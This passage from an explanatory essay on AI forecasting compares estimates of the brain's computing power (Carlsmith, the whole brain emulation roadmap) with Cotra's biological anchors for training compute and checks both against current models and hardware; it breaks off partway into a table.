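Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high.

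Programmers can imitate an old computer with little computing power by reproducing what its chips do to the data and ignoring the electronics. They know which details matter because engineers designed the machine. Nobody knows this about the brain, so a cautious simulation has to include many details that may turn out to be irrelevant.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 Oxford workshop, estimated the compute needed to run such a model at different levels of detail. It also extrapolated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy the hardware. In each range below, the earlier year assumes prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later year assumes they follow the trend for ordinary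 computers.

| What the model tracks | Items | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Firing of single neurons (spiking neural network) | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels within neurons (electrophysiology) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small chemicals (metabolome) | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
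| Concentrations of proteins (proteome) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The levels differ so much mostly because smaller things are more numerous and change faster, so the computer must update more items more often. The compute per update rises only from 1 FLOP to about 1,000, which accounts for three of the 28 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows.

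Carlsmith noticed a small inconsistency in the spiking-network figure. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP per update, so updating 10¹⁵ connections 1,000 times a second would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the figure they give.

Real simulations provide a rough check on the table. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ simple neurons with 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors running at 3 GHz, and simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. That is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ processor cycles, so the roadmap's 10¹⁸ looks about right for a model of this kind. He saved memory by regenerating the connections whenever the program needed them, so the network wasn't a copy of any real brain.

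A more detailed simulation in 2006 had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. It ran on a machine with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and took almost 6,000 seconds to simulate one second. Scaled to 10¹⁵ synapses running in real time, that comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the table's figure for electrophysiology.

The level of detail a working emulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where small, fast events affect large, slow ones only through their averages. This is why physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following every atom. They can't do this with turbulence, because small eddies change large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured a level between the spiking network and the metabolome, a spread of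 seven orders of magnitude. The participants were mostly people interested in emulation, not a sample of neuroscientists.

### How the roadmap's forecasts turned out

The supercomputer-based forecast that simulating a spiking network would be affordable in 2019 was too early. A million dollars' worth of RTX 5080 graphics cards, released in 2025, performs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth of the estimated requirement. The later date of 2042 still looks reasonable.

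Sandberg and Bostrom also gave dates for a $1 billion project, which work out to 2008 and 2023 for a spiking network. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 at a cost of about $600 million, so the 2023 date, which came from the trend for ordinary computers, was again a good forecast.

Hardware is no longer the obstacle for a large company, at least for simulating a brain as a spiking network. Renting the thousand or so H100 chips needed for this cost $2,000 to $3,000 an hour in 2025. At 40% utilisation, the New Carlisle data centre could run about 280 spiking networks of human size in real time, if memory and communication between chips allowed it. It would run an electrophysiological model about 36 times slower than real time and take ten hours to simulate one second of the metabolome.

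The data needed to simulate a human brain is still missing. Experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the computer's tracing of cells in one cubic millimetre of human cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion person-hours at that rate, though AI is making the work much faster.

A wiring diagram isn't enough either. Researchers have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power wasn't the main reason.

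Language models can't be used to test the roadmap's figures, because they don't emulate a brain. A model that did all human cognitive work at 10¹² FLOP/s would show that human-level AI needs less compute than the roadmap estimates for emulation, but emulating a brain could still take 10²² FLOP/s.

### Carlsmith's count of signals

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate for its own AI forecasts. The project grew out of arguments by one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and he compares his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge to study is an old one. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

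He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signals. It resembles the synapse counts by Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil but assumes a much lower signal rate. Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal:

$$\text{low: } 10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

$$\text{high: } 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

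Neurons signal at a low rate largely because the brain's energy supply is limited. Carlsmith cites an estimate that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 signals per second each, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The low figure of one FLOP per signal covers adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for each signal's rise and fall, and for changes in the synapses as the brain learns.

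A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest artificial neurons, updated 100 times a second, would need 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, would need about 10¹⁷. The range for synapses is the same, but Carlsmith warns that he didn't derive the two independently.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals would add much to the compute needed. Many hormone-like chemicals spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

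The main weakness of Carlsmith's estimate is the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between signals. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith's assumption accounts for most of the difference between his range and the roadmap's estimate for a spiking network.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The neurons themselves may also do more computation than Carlsmith allowed for. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex. They needed a network of seven layers, which Carlsmith calculated would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. At that rate 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

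Nearly all the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed it from the model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith found the result interesting but didn't change his range, partly because a better search might find a smaller network for the full neuron.

That caution proved justified in 2023, when Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model with fewer than 10,000 parameters by using artificial neurons with a slowly fading memory. At two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, this comes to 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, a thousandth of the earlier figure. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most have only a few inputs and should be much simpler. Applying the new figure to the other 17 billion or so gives 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range. Most tasks probably don't depend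 on the exact timing of every signal, so even this may be more compute than they require.

Work on the fruit fly also supports using simple models of neurons. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used such a diagram to simulate the whole brain, with each neuron adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Feeding is a fairly simple behaviour and the simulated fly didn't learn anything, so this is only modest evidence about the human cortex. The result is still better than one would have expected from the long effort on the worm.

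### Scaling up from the retina

Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's, is to estimate the compute needed to replace one part of the brain and scale up. He used two neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina. One, trained on salamander data, needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, and the other, trained on primate data, needs about 10⁸. For a million fibres, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of 10⁹.

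The networks do a harder job than Moravec had in mind, since they predict nerve signals, while his programs only detected edges and movement. The compute they need per fibre is also uncertain. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per fibre when it covers the handful of cells in a typical experiment, and would need 10⁷ only if researchers could extend it to 2,500 cells.

The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. With Moravec's lower figure included, the method gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the retina may not be typical of the brain.

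Carlsmith also compared image-recognition programs with the visual cortex, which is difficult because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. He took these comparisons as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, was more confident after comparing programs for vision, speech and translation with the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

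### The energy limit

An upper limit comes from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is

$$(1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

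$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016. He used a lower energy per bit, probably by mistake, since it matches what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one. The error makes little difference to a bound this loose.

The conversion to FLOP/s is the weak step, because it assumes that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need. Operations that erase nothing have no minimum energy requirement, and a physical process that uses little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit.

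Real neurons are much less efficient than this. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy, an estimate Carlsmith cites in a note. Dividing the limit by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, within the range of his mechanistic estimate. A bit isn't a FLOP, so the agreement is only weak evidence for his estimate.

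### AI Impacts' estimate from communication

A computer also has to move information around, and AI Impacts used this to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. Its measure is traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which normally describes how fast a supercomputer can follow the links in a large network. In the brain, each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The few computers it compared managed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, the low end is

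$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{13}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{16} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

and the high end is between 3 and 4 × 10¹⁷.

This method and the mechanistic method both start from the number of signals crossing synapses, so neither is an independent check on the other. Using the computers' ratio amounts to allowing about 600 FLOP per signal, while Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. There is no particular reason to expect the brain to share that ratio. Chip designers can add arithmetic more easily than communication, while the brain has an enormous amount of wiring and may do little arithmetic for each signal it sends. AI Impacts' figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Carlsmith included the method mainly to encourage further work and didn't check its numbers.

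### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Of the four methods, Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic one, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ at under 10%. This leaves considerable room for a requirement between those two figures. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts he consulted were more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

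Even so, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Recordings from living brains show that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can depend on about ten independent variables. If many neurons carry the same information to protect it from noise, a computer with reliable parts could replace the group with a few numbers. With more time, he would have investigated this next.

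The lack of a human-level program for the H100 chip, which reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, doesn't refute a claim about how much compute is enough. Carlsmith said in 2020 that his figures didn't imply human-level AI was close. Newer work on neurons hasn't given any strong reason to change his range, and the result that most challenged it has weakened by a factor of a thousand.

### Current models against 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

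A person talking at an ordinary pace produces about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. At that speed, language models use far less than Carlsmith's central figure:

| Model | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at talking speed | 10¹⁵ is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 4,500 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹² | 410 times |
| Opus 4.x (Nesov's guess) | 9 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10¹² | 370 times |

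All three are below even the bottom of his range, 10¹³.

This is partly because the models do less than a brain. While R1 generates an answer, it doesn't also process vision, keep a body upright or change its parameters to remember the conversation. Even the best public model of late 2026, which is newer than these, matches a professional on only two in five freelance projects.

But the missing abilities probably can't explain a factor of several hundred. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain to stop severe epileptic seizures. In a study that Carlsmith cites, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 such patients, though the half they lost may already have been working badly. If talking and reasoning take half the brain, or even a tenth of it, they would use 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more by Carlsmith's central figure. They would have to take less than 0.3% of the brain to account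 for the whole gap with Opus.

The brain's work may require much less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting signals may overestimate the brain's useful computation, as counting transistors does for the V100. The brain's cells are also slow and unreliable, and much of their activity may only make up for those faults. Language models are evidence that some human tasks need far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is consistent with Carlsmith's claim.

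Talking speed is also a poor measure of how hard a mind is working. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that people's movements, including speech, convey only about 10 to 40 bits a second, however much thought goes into them. A mathematician may think for a week and then write one page. Reasoning models likewise produce thousands of tokens that nobody reads, so comparing the total compute used for a task is fairer.

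At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an hour of a person's work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If an AI agent needs a million tokens for the same job, R1 would use 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the person's total, and a model of the size Nesov guesses for Opus would use a quarter. A thousand agents of that size would together use as much as a person does in 250 hours, or about six working weeks.

On that basis, the gap nearly closes for long, difficult tasks but remains for easy ones. R1 can write a 300-token answer with 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, which by Carlsmith's estimate is what a brain uses in a fiftieth of a second. A person would need well over a minute to say that answer aloud. The brain figure therefore looks too high as an estimate of the compute needed for routine writing, but on hard problems current models may not use much less compute than a brain. Developers could test this by publishing how many tokens their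 models use on tasks that METR has timed people doing.

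## Cotra's biological anchors for training compute

Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith estimated running compute, but Cotra estimated training compute in her 2020 draft report. Her central estimate was about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 60 million times the compute used in the largest known training run as of late 2026. That figure assumes 2020 methods. Methods have improved a great deal since then, so the real gap is much smaller, though estimates of how much smaller vary widely.

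### The question and the anchors

Cotra defined a transformative model as one whose effect would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Many copies of it would raise economic growth about tenfold, to about 30% a year. The model could do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of scientific research so well that other powerful technologies followed within a few years. She assumed in her estimates that researchers would have a few years to prepare the training run.

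Nobody had trained a human-level model, so Cotra estimated the computation in the biological processes that produced human intelligence. It isn't obvious where to start counting, because a brain learns from birth, but evolution had shaped its ability to learn long before that. She therefore used six anchors and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | Biological starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
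|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain, with useful feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Speed of the brain and size of the genome, with feedback every 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain, with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
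| Long-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain, with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Some summaries count fewer anchors. Epoch AI counts four because it treats the three neural-network anchors as one, while the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) counts five. Some of their numbers also differ from the table, which follows Cotra's report. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights, and the blog post puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

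Cotra released the report as a draft. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the particular estimates "very much in flux" and said she had put most of her effort into the structure.

### The lifetime anchor

This anchor assumes that training a model takes roughly as much computation as a child's brain does while growing up. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and about 32 years to reach peak productivity, that is

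$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra thought this was much too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary, mainly because machines need far more experience than people. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces or of how objects move. Her adviser Paul Christiano also found, in an informal comparison, that human artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

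That gave 10²⁷ FLOP, which Cotra raised further with an economic argument. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If something near that amount were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have spent the money. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, reducing the lower values most. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸.

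### The neural-network anchors

The three neural-network anchors start from the size of the model and then work out how much data a model of that size needs.

Cotra assumed that the model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. Existing networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and she thought 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would match a human pace. From these figures, she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

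To get the amount of data, she extended a trend from existing models, in which data grows a little more slowly than size:

$$1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14} \text{ data points}$$

The remaining question is how much experience makes up one data point, which Cotra called the horizon length. She defined it as the average amount of data the model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can learn from every word, while a model learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI "horizons" back to this part of her report.

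For the medium-horizon anchor, the middle of the range is about 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ subjective seconds. Multiplying the three central values gives

$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^{4}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra drew each input from a wide range and took the median of the simulated results, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is about a seventh of the product of the central values. The short and long anchors use the same model with typical horizons of 32 seconds and one year. Multiplying their central values gives about 20 times her simulated median for the short anchor and about twice her median for the long one.

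Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that no hand-written training method came close to that. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution did this for animals, but feedback on whether a change had helped took roughly a generation, which meant months or years.

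Long horizons make even small models expensive to train. For a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, Cotra assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. She estimated that training this 3-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took, and cost $200 million at 2020 prices.

She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they reward a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, which is close to what reasoning models now do. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasted about twenty, and its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

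Most real training would mix horizons. Cotra tried a simple model in which a share *q* of the data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 makes the effective horizon about 150,000 times as long, from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training compute rises in proportion.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* accepts that data should probably grow in proportion to the number of parameters but questions the extra multiplier for horizon length.

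### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify every synapse but enough to grow a brain that learns well. The genome anchor therefore assumes a model that uses as much compute per second as those in the neural-network anchors but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, with a horizon of about five years. Having so few parameters, the model needs much less training data, so the median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, lower than the medium-horizon anchor's even though the horizon is far longer.

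Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, since it would have to do more than a million times as many operations per parameter as ordinary networks. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon. But mice have about as much DNA as people, so even this reading implied that the video-game learner should have cost only $2 million to $3 million, and nobody had built one.

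The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system over about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. As the typical creature Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses, which she credited with 10⁴ FLOP/s. She assumed that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

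Cotra thought researchers could do better than evolution, because natural populations are larger than a search for intelligence needs and an animal's survival depends a lot on luck. She still didn't adjust this total, partly to offset what it omits, such as the precursors of neurons.

### Combining the anchors

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single distribution. Each anchor is a range several orders of magnitude wide, and the ranges overlap. The combined median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because that anchor has 30% of the weight and the anchors with lower medians have 35%. At 2020 prices, a training run of that size would have cost more than 3,000 times the world's annual economic output.

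This weighted mixture is unusual because its hypotheses contradict one another. At most one can be about right, so errors don't cancel out in the median as they do in an average of several measurements. The economist David Roodman directed his main criticism at this "ecumenical" approach when he reviewed a draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

### The dispute over the nematodes

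Critics cite the nematodes as a sign that the method is broken. They argue that the computation done by billions of worms has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent, so an analyst who arrives at such a number should discard it and begin to doubt the reasoning behind it. If the same reasoning produced the other anchors, they argue, those deserve no more trust.

Astral Codex Ten defends the result by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the estimate about where the medium-horizon anchor alone would put it. The weights support this, since their halfway point still falls on the medium-horizon anchor if the evolution anchor is removed, or if both the evolution and lifetime anchors are.

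The blog post also says that the calculation correctly treats every animal except nematodes as a rounding error. Cotra's own figures don't quite support this for the present day, since seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 10²⁵ she gives for all nematodes. But the worm stood in for the average ancestor over a period when large brains were mostly rare or absent. Counting the large brains in full would perhaps double the total, which hardly matters for a figure this rough.

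Cotra used the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound, arguing for a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI. The bound affects the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 but not the median estimate. She had one good argument that the bound was generous. By the anchor's measure, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so it should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it was.

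*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues in response that the total may not be a ceiling, since it covers the animals' brains but leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world they lived in. This omission is small for the other anchors, because storing text or running a simple game takes little compute. Simulating a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve in could take far more. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), collected such objections along with the size of their effects, and tried an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

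The critics are right that 10⁴¹ is a poor guess at what training requires, but that anchor has too little influence on the median to be a good reason to reject the forecast. An error in model size or horizon length would be a better reason, because those two estimates determine four of the six anchors, including the one at the median.

### The date, and the revision of 2022

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

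The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Other inputs she considered defensible gave very different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative, best-guess and aggressive versions put the chance by 2036 at 2%, 18% and 45%. The conservative median was 2090. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative.

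Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. She also thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, partly because there is so much code to learn from and computers can check new code quickly. Another reason was that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

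The revision lowered the compute requirement as well as changing the growth rates, because the lower bar and the shorter horizon both reduce the compute needed. If all the neural-network weight moved to the short-horizon anchor, the median requirement would fall by a factor of about 3,000, from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 10³¹ FLOP.

### Passing the lifetime anchor

Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by April 2022, when Google announced its language model PaLM. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM could explain a joke it hadn't seen before, write short programs and solve 58% of a set of primary-school maths problems, but it could not do a job. GPT-4, released a year later, took about 20 times the lifetime figure to train. It did well on professional exams but still failed most tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

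The figure of 10²⁴ depends on how much the brain computes. Over Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime of brain computation is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3's training compute exceeded the bottom of that range in 2020, and Grok 3's exceeded the top in early 2025. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So one lifetime of brain computation was not enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2020 or 2025. It may be enough with a better method, since children learn with that amount.

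Cotra had expected this, so she multiplied the figure by 1,000 and still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. GPT-3 illustrates her point about experience. It was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, but people still learned most jobs far better. Its training used less than one lifetime's worth of computation because the model was so much smaller than a brain.

Her adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP is harder to check. No known run has used that much, but the estimate should be compared with effective compute, which also accounts for algorithmic progress. The table converts the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, the largest known run, into 2020 terms at three rates of algorithmic progress. The first rate is Cotra's own assumption and the second is a later estimate from Epoch AI's data, both as given in Astral Codex Ten. The third and highest is the best guess from Epoch AI's newsletter.

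| Yearly gain from better methods | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Anchor medians passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 × 10²⁷ | None |
| 3 times | 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 10 times | 5 × 10³¹ | Lifetime and short-horizon |

With a gain of three times a year or more, the lifetime anchor's median looks too low, because economic growth has not come close to 30% a year. This evidence isn't decisive, since half of the anchor's probability lies above its median and a model's full effect on the economy would take some years to show.

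### What can be tested about the other anchors

The higher anchors can't yet fail in this way, but two of the assumptions behind them can be compared with real models.

One is model size. Cotra's framework implied that the networks of 2020 should be only somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice. A mouse's brain has about 10¹² synapses. If Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters is right, the Opus 4.x models are smaller than that, and some 700 times smaller than her transformative model. Yet one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could do software tasks that take people hours. No mouse-sized network should have managed that on her assumptions. (A mouse is still much better at finding its way through a field.)

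Research on scaling could imply a higher or a lower compute requirement than Cotra estimated. In a comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she noted that DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not more slowly as she had assumed. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, her model would need nine times as many data points, which raises the compute requirement. But another commenter argued that the model could then be much smaller than a brain. Animals can't easily double their experience, because they would have to live twice as long, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data. The performance of Opus fits the second argument better.

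The other assumption is horizon length. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative. This argument confuses two kinds of horizon. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task time horizon, the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, at 4 hours 49 minutes (95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20). Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback while it learns.

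Opus 4.5 learned much of what it knows by predicting the next token, with feedback several times per subjective second. If a model trained that way can do tasks that take people hours, short-horizon training carries over to longer work, as the short-horizon anchor assumes. But feedback in reinforcement learning can be much less frequent. When a model gets a single score after writing 30,000 tokens, the feedback comes after nearly three subjective hours, which is in the medium range. The evidence favours shorter horizons, but it doesn't show which anchor is nearest, because labs don't publish how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training.

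The medium, long, genome and evolution anchors could turn out too high if a transformative model arrives with much less effective compute than they specify. But even then, the estimates would be hard to judge, because effective compute depends on how quickly methods have improved. Suppose a 10²⁸ FLOP run produced such a model in 2027. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and Cotra's median requirement would be more than a thousand times too high. If they had improved tenfold a year, it would be equivalent to 10³⁵ FLOP, and her median would be within a factor of four of that figure.

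## Why Cotra's forecast date now looks too late

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to figures that the blogger Scott Alexander collected on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Most of the error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of her forecast she had studied least. If her compute requirement is right and growth stays this fast, training runs will reach it in the early 2030s. People still disagree about whether her model was sound apart from one wrong number or could never have worked.

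### Expected and measured growth

Cotra forecast spending on the largest training run, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 post about her report, she extended the recent growth in spending until one run cost $1 billion in 2025, then assumed slower growth. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she assumed it would halve every 2.5 years because she had heard good things about upcoming chips.

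The table shows Cotra's assumptions as yearly factors. The measured values come from Epoch AI's data, as reported by John Crox and by Alexander, who drew on Crox's 2025 analysis.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Yearly factor | Measured |
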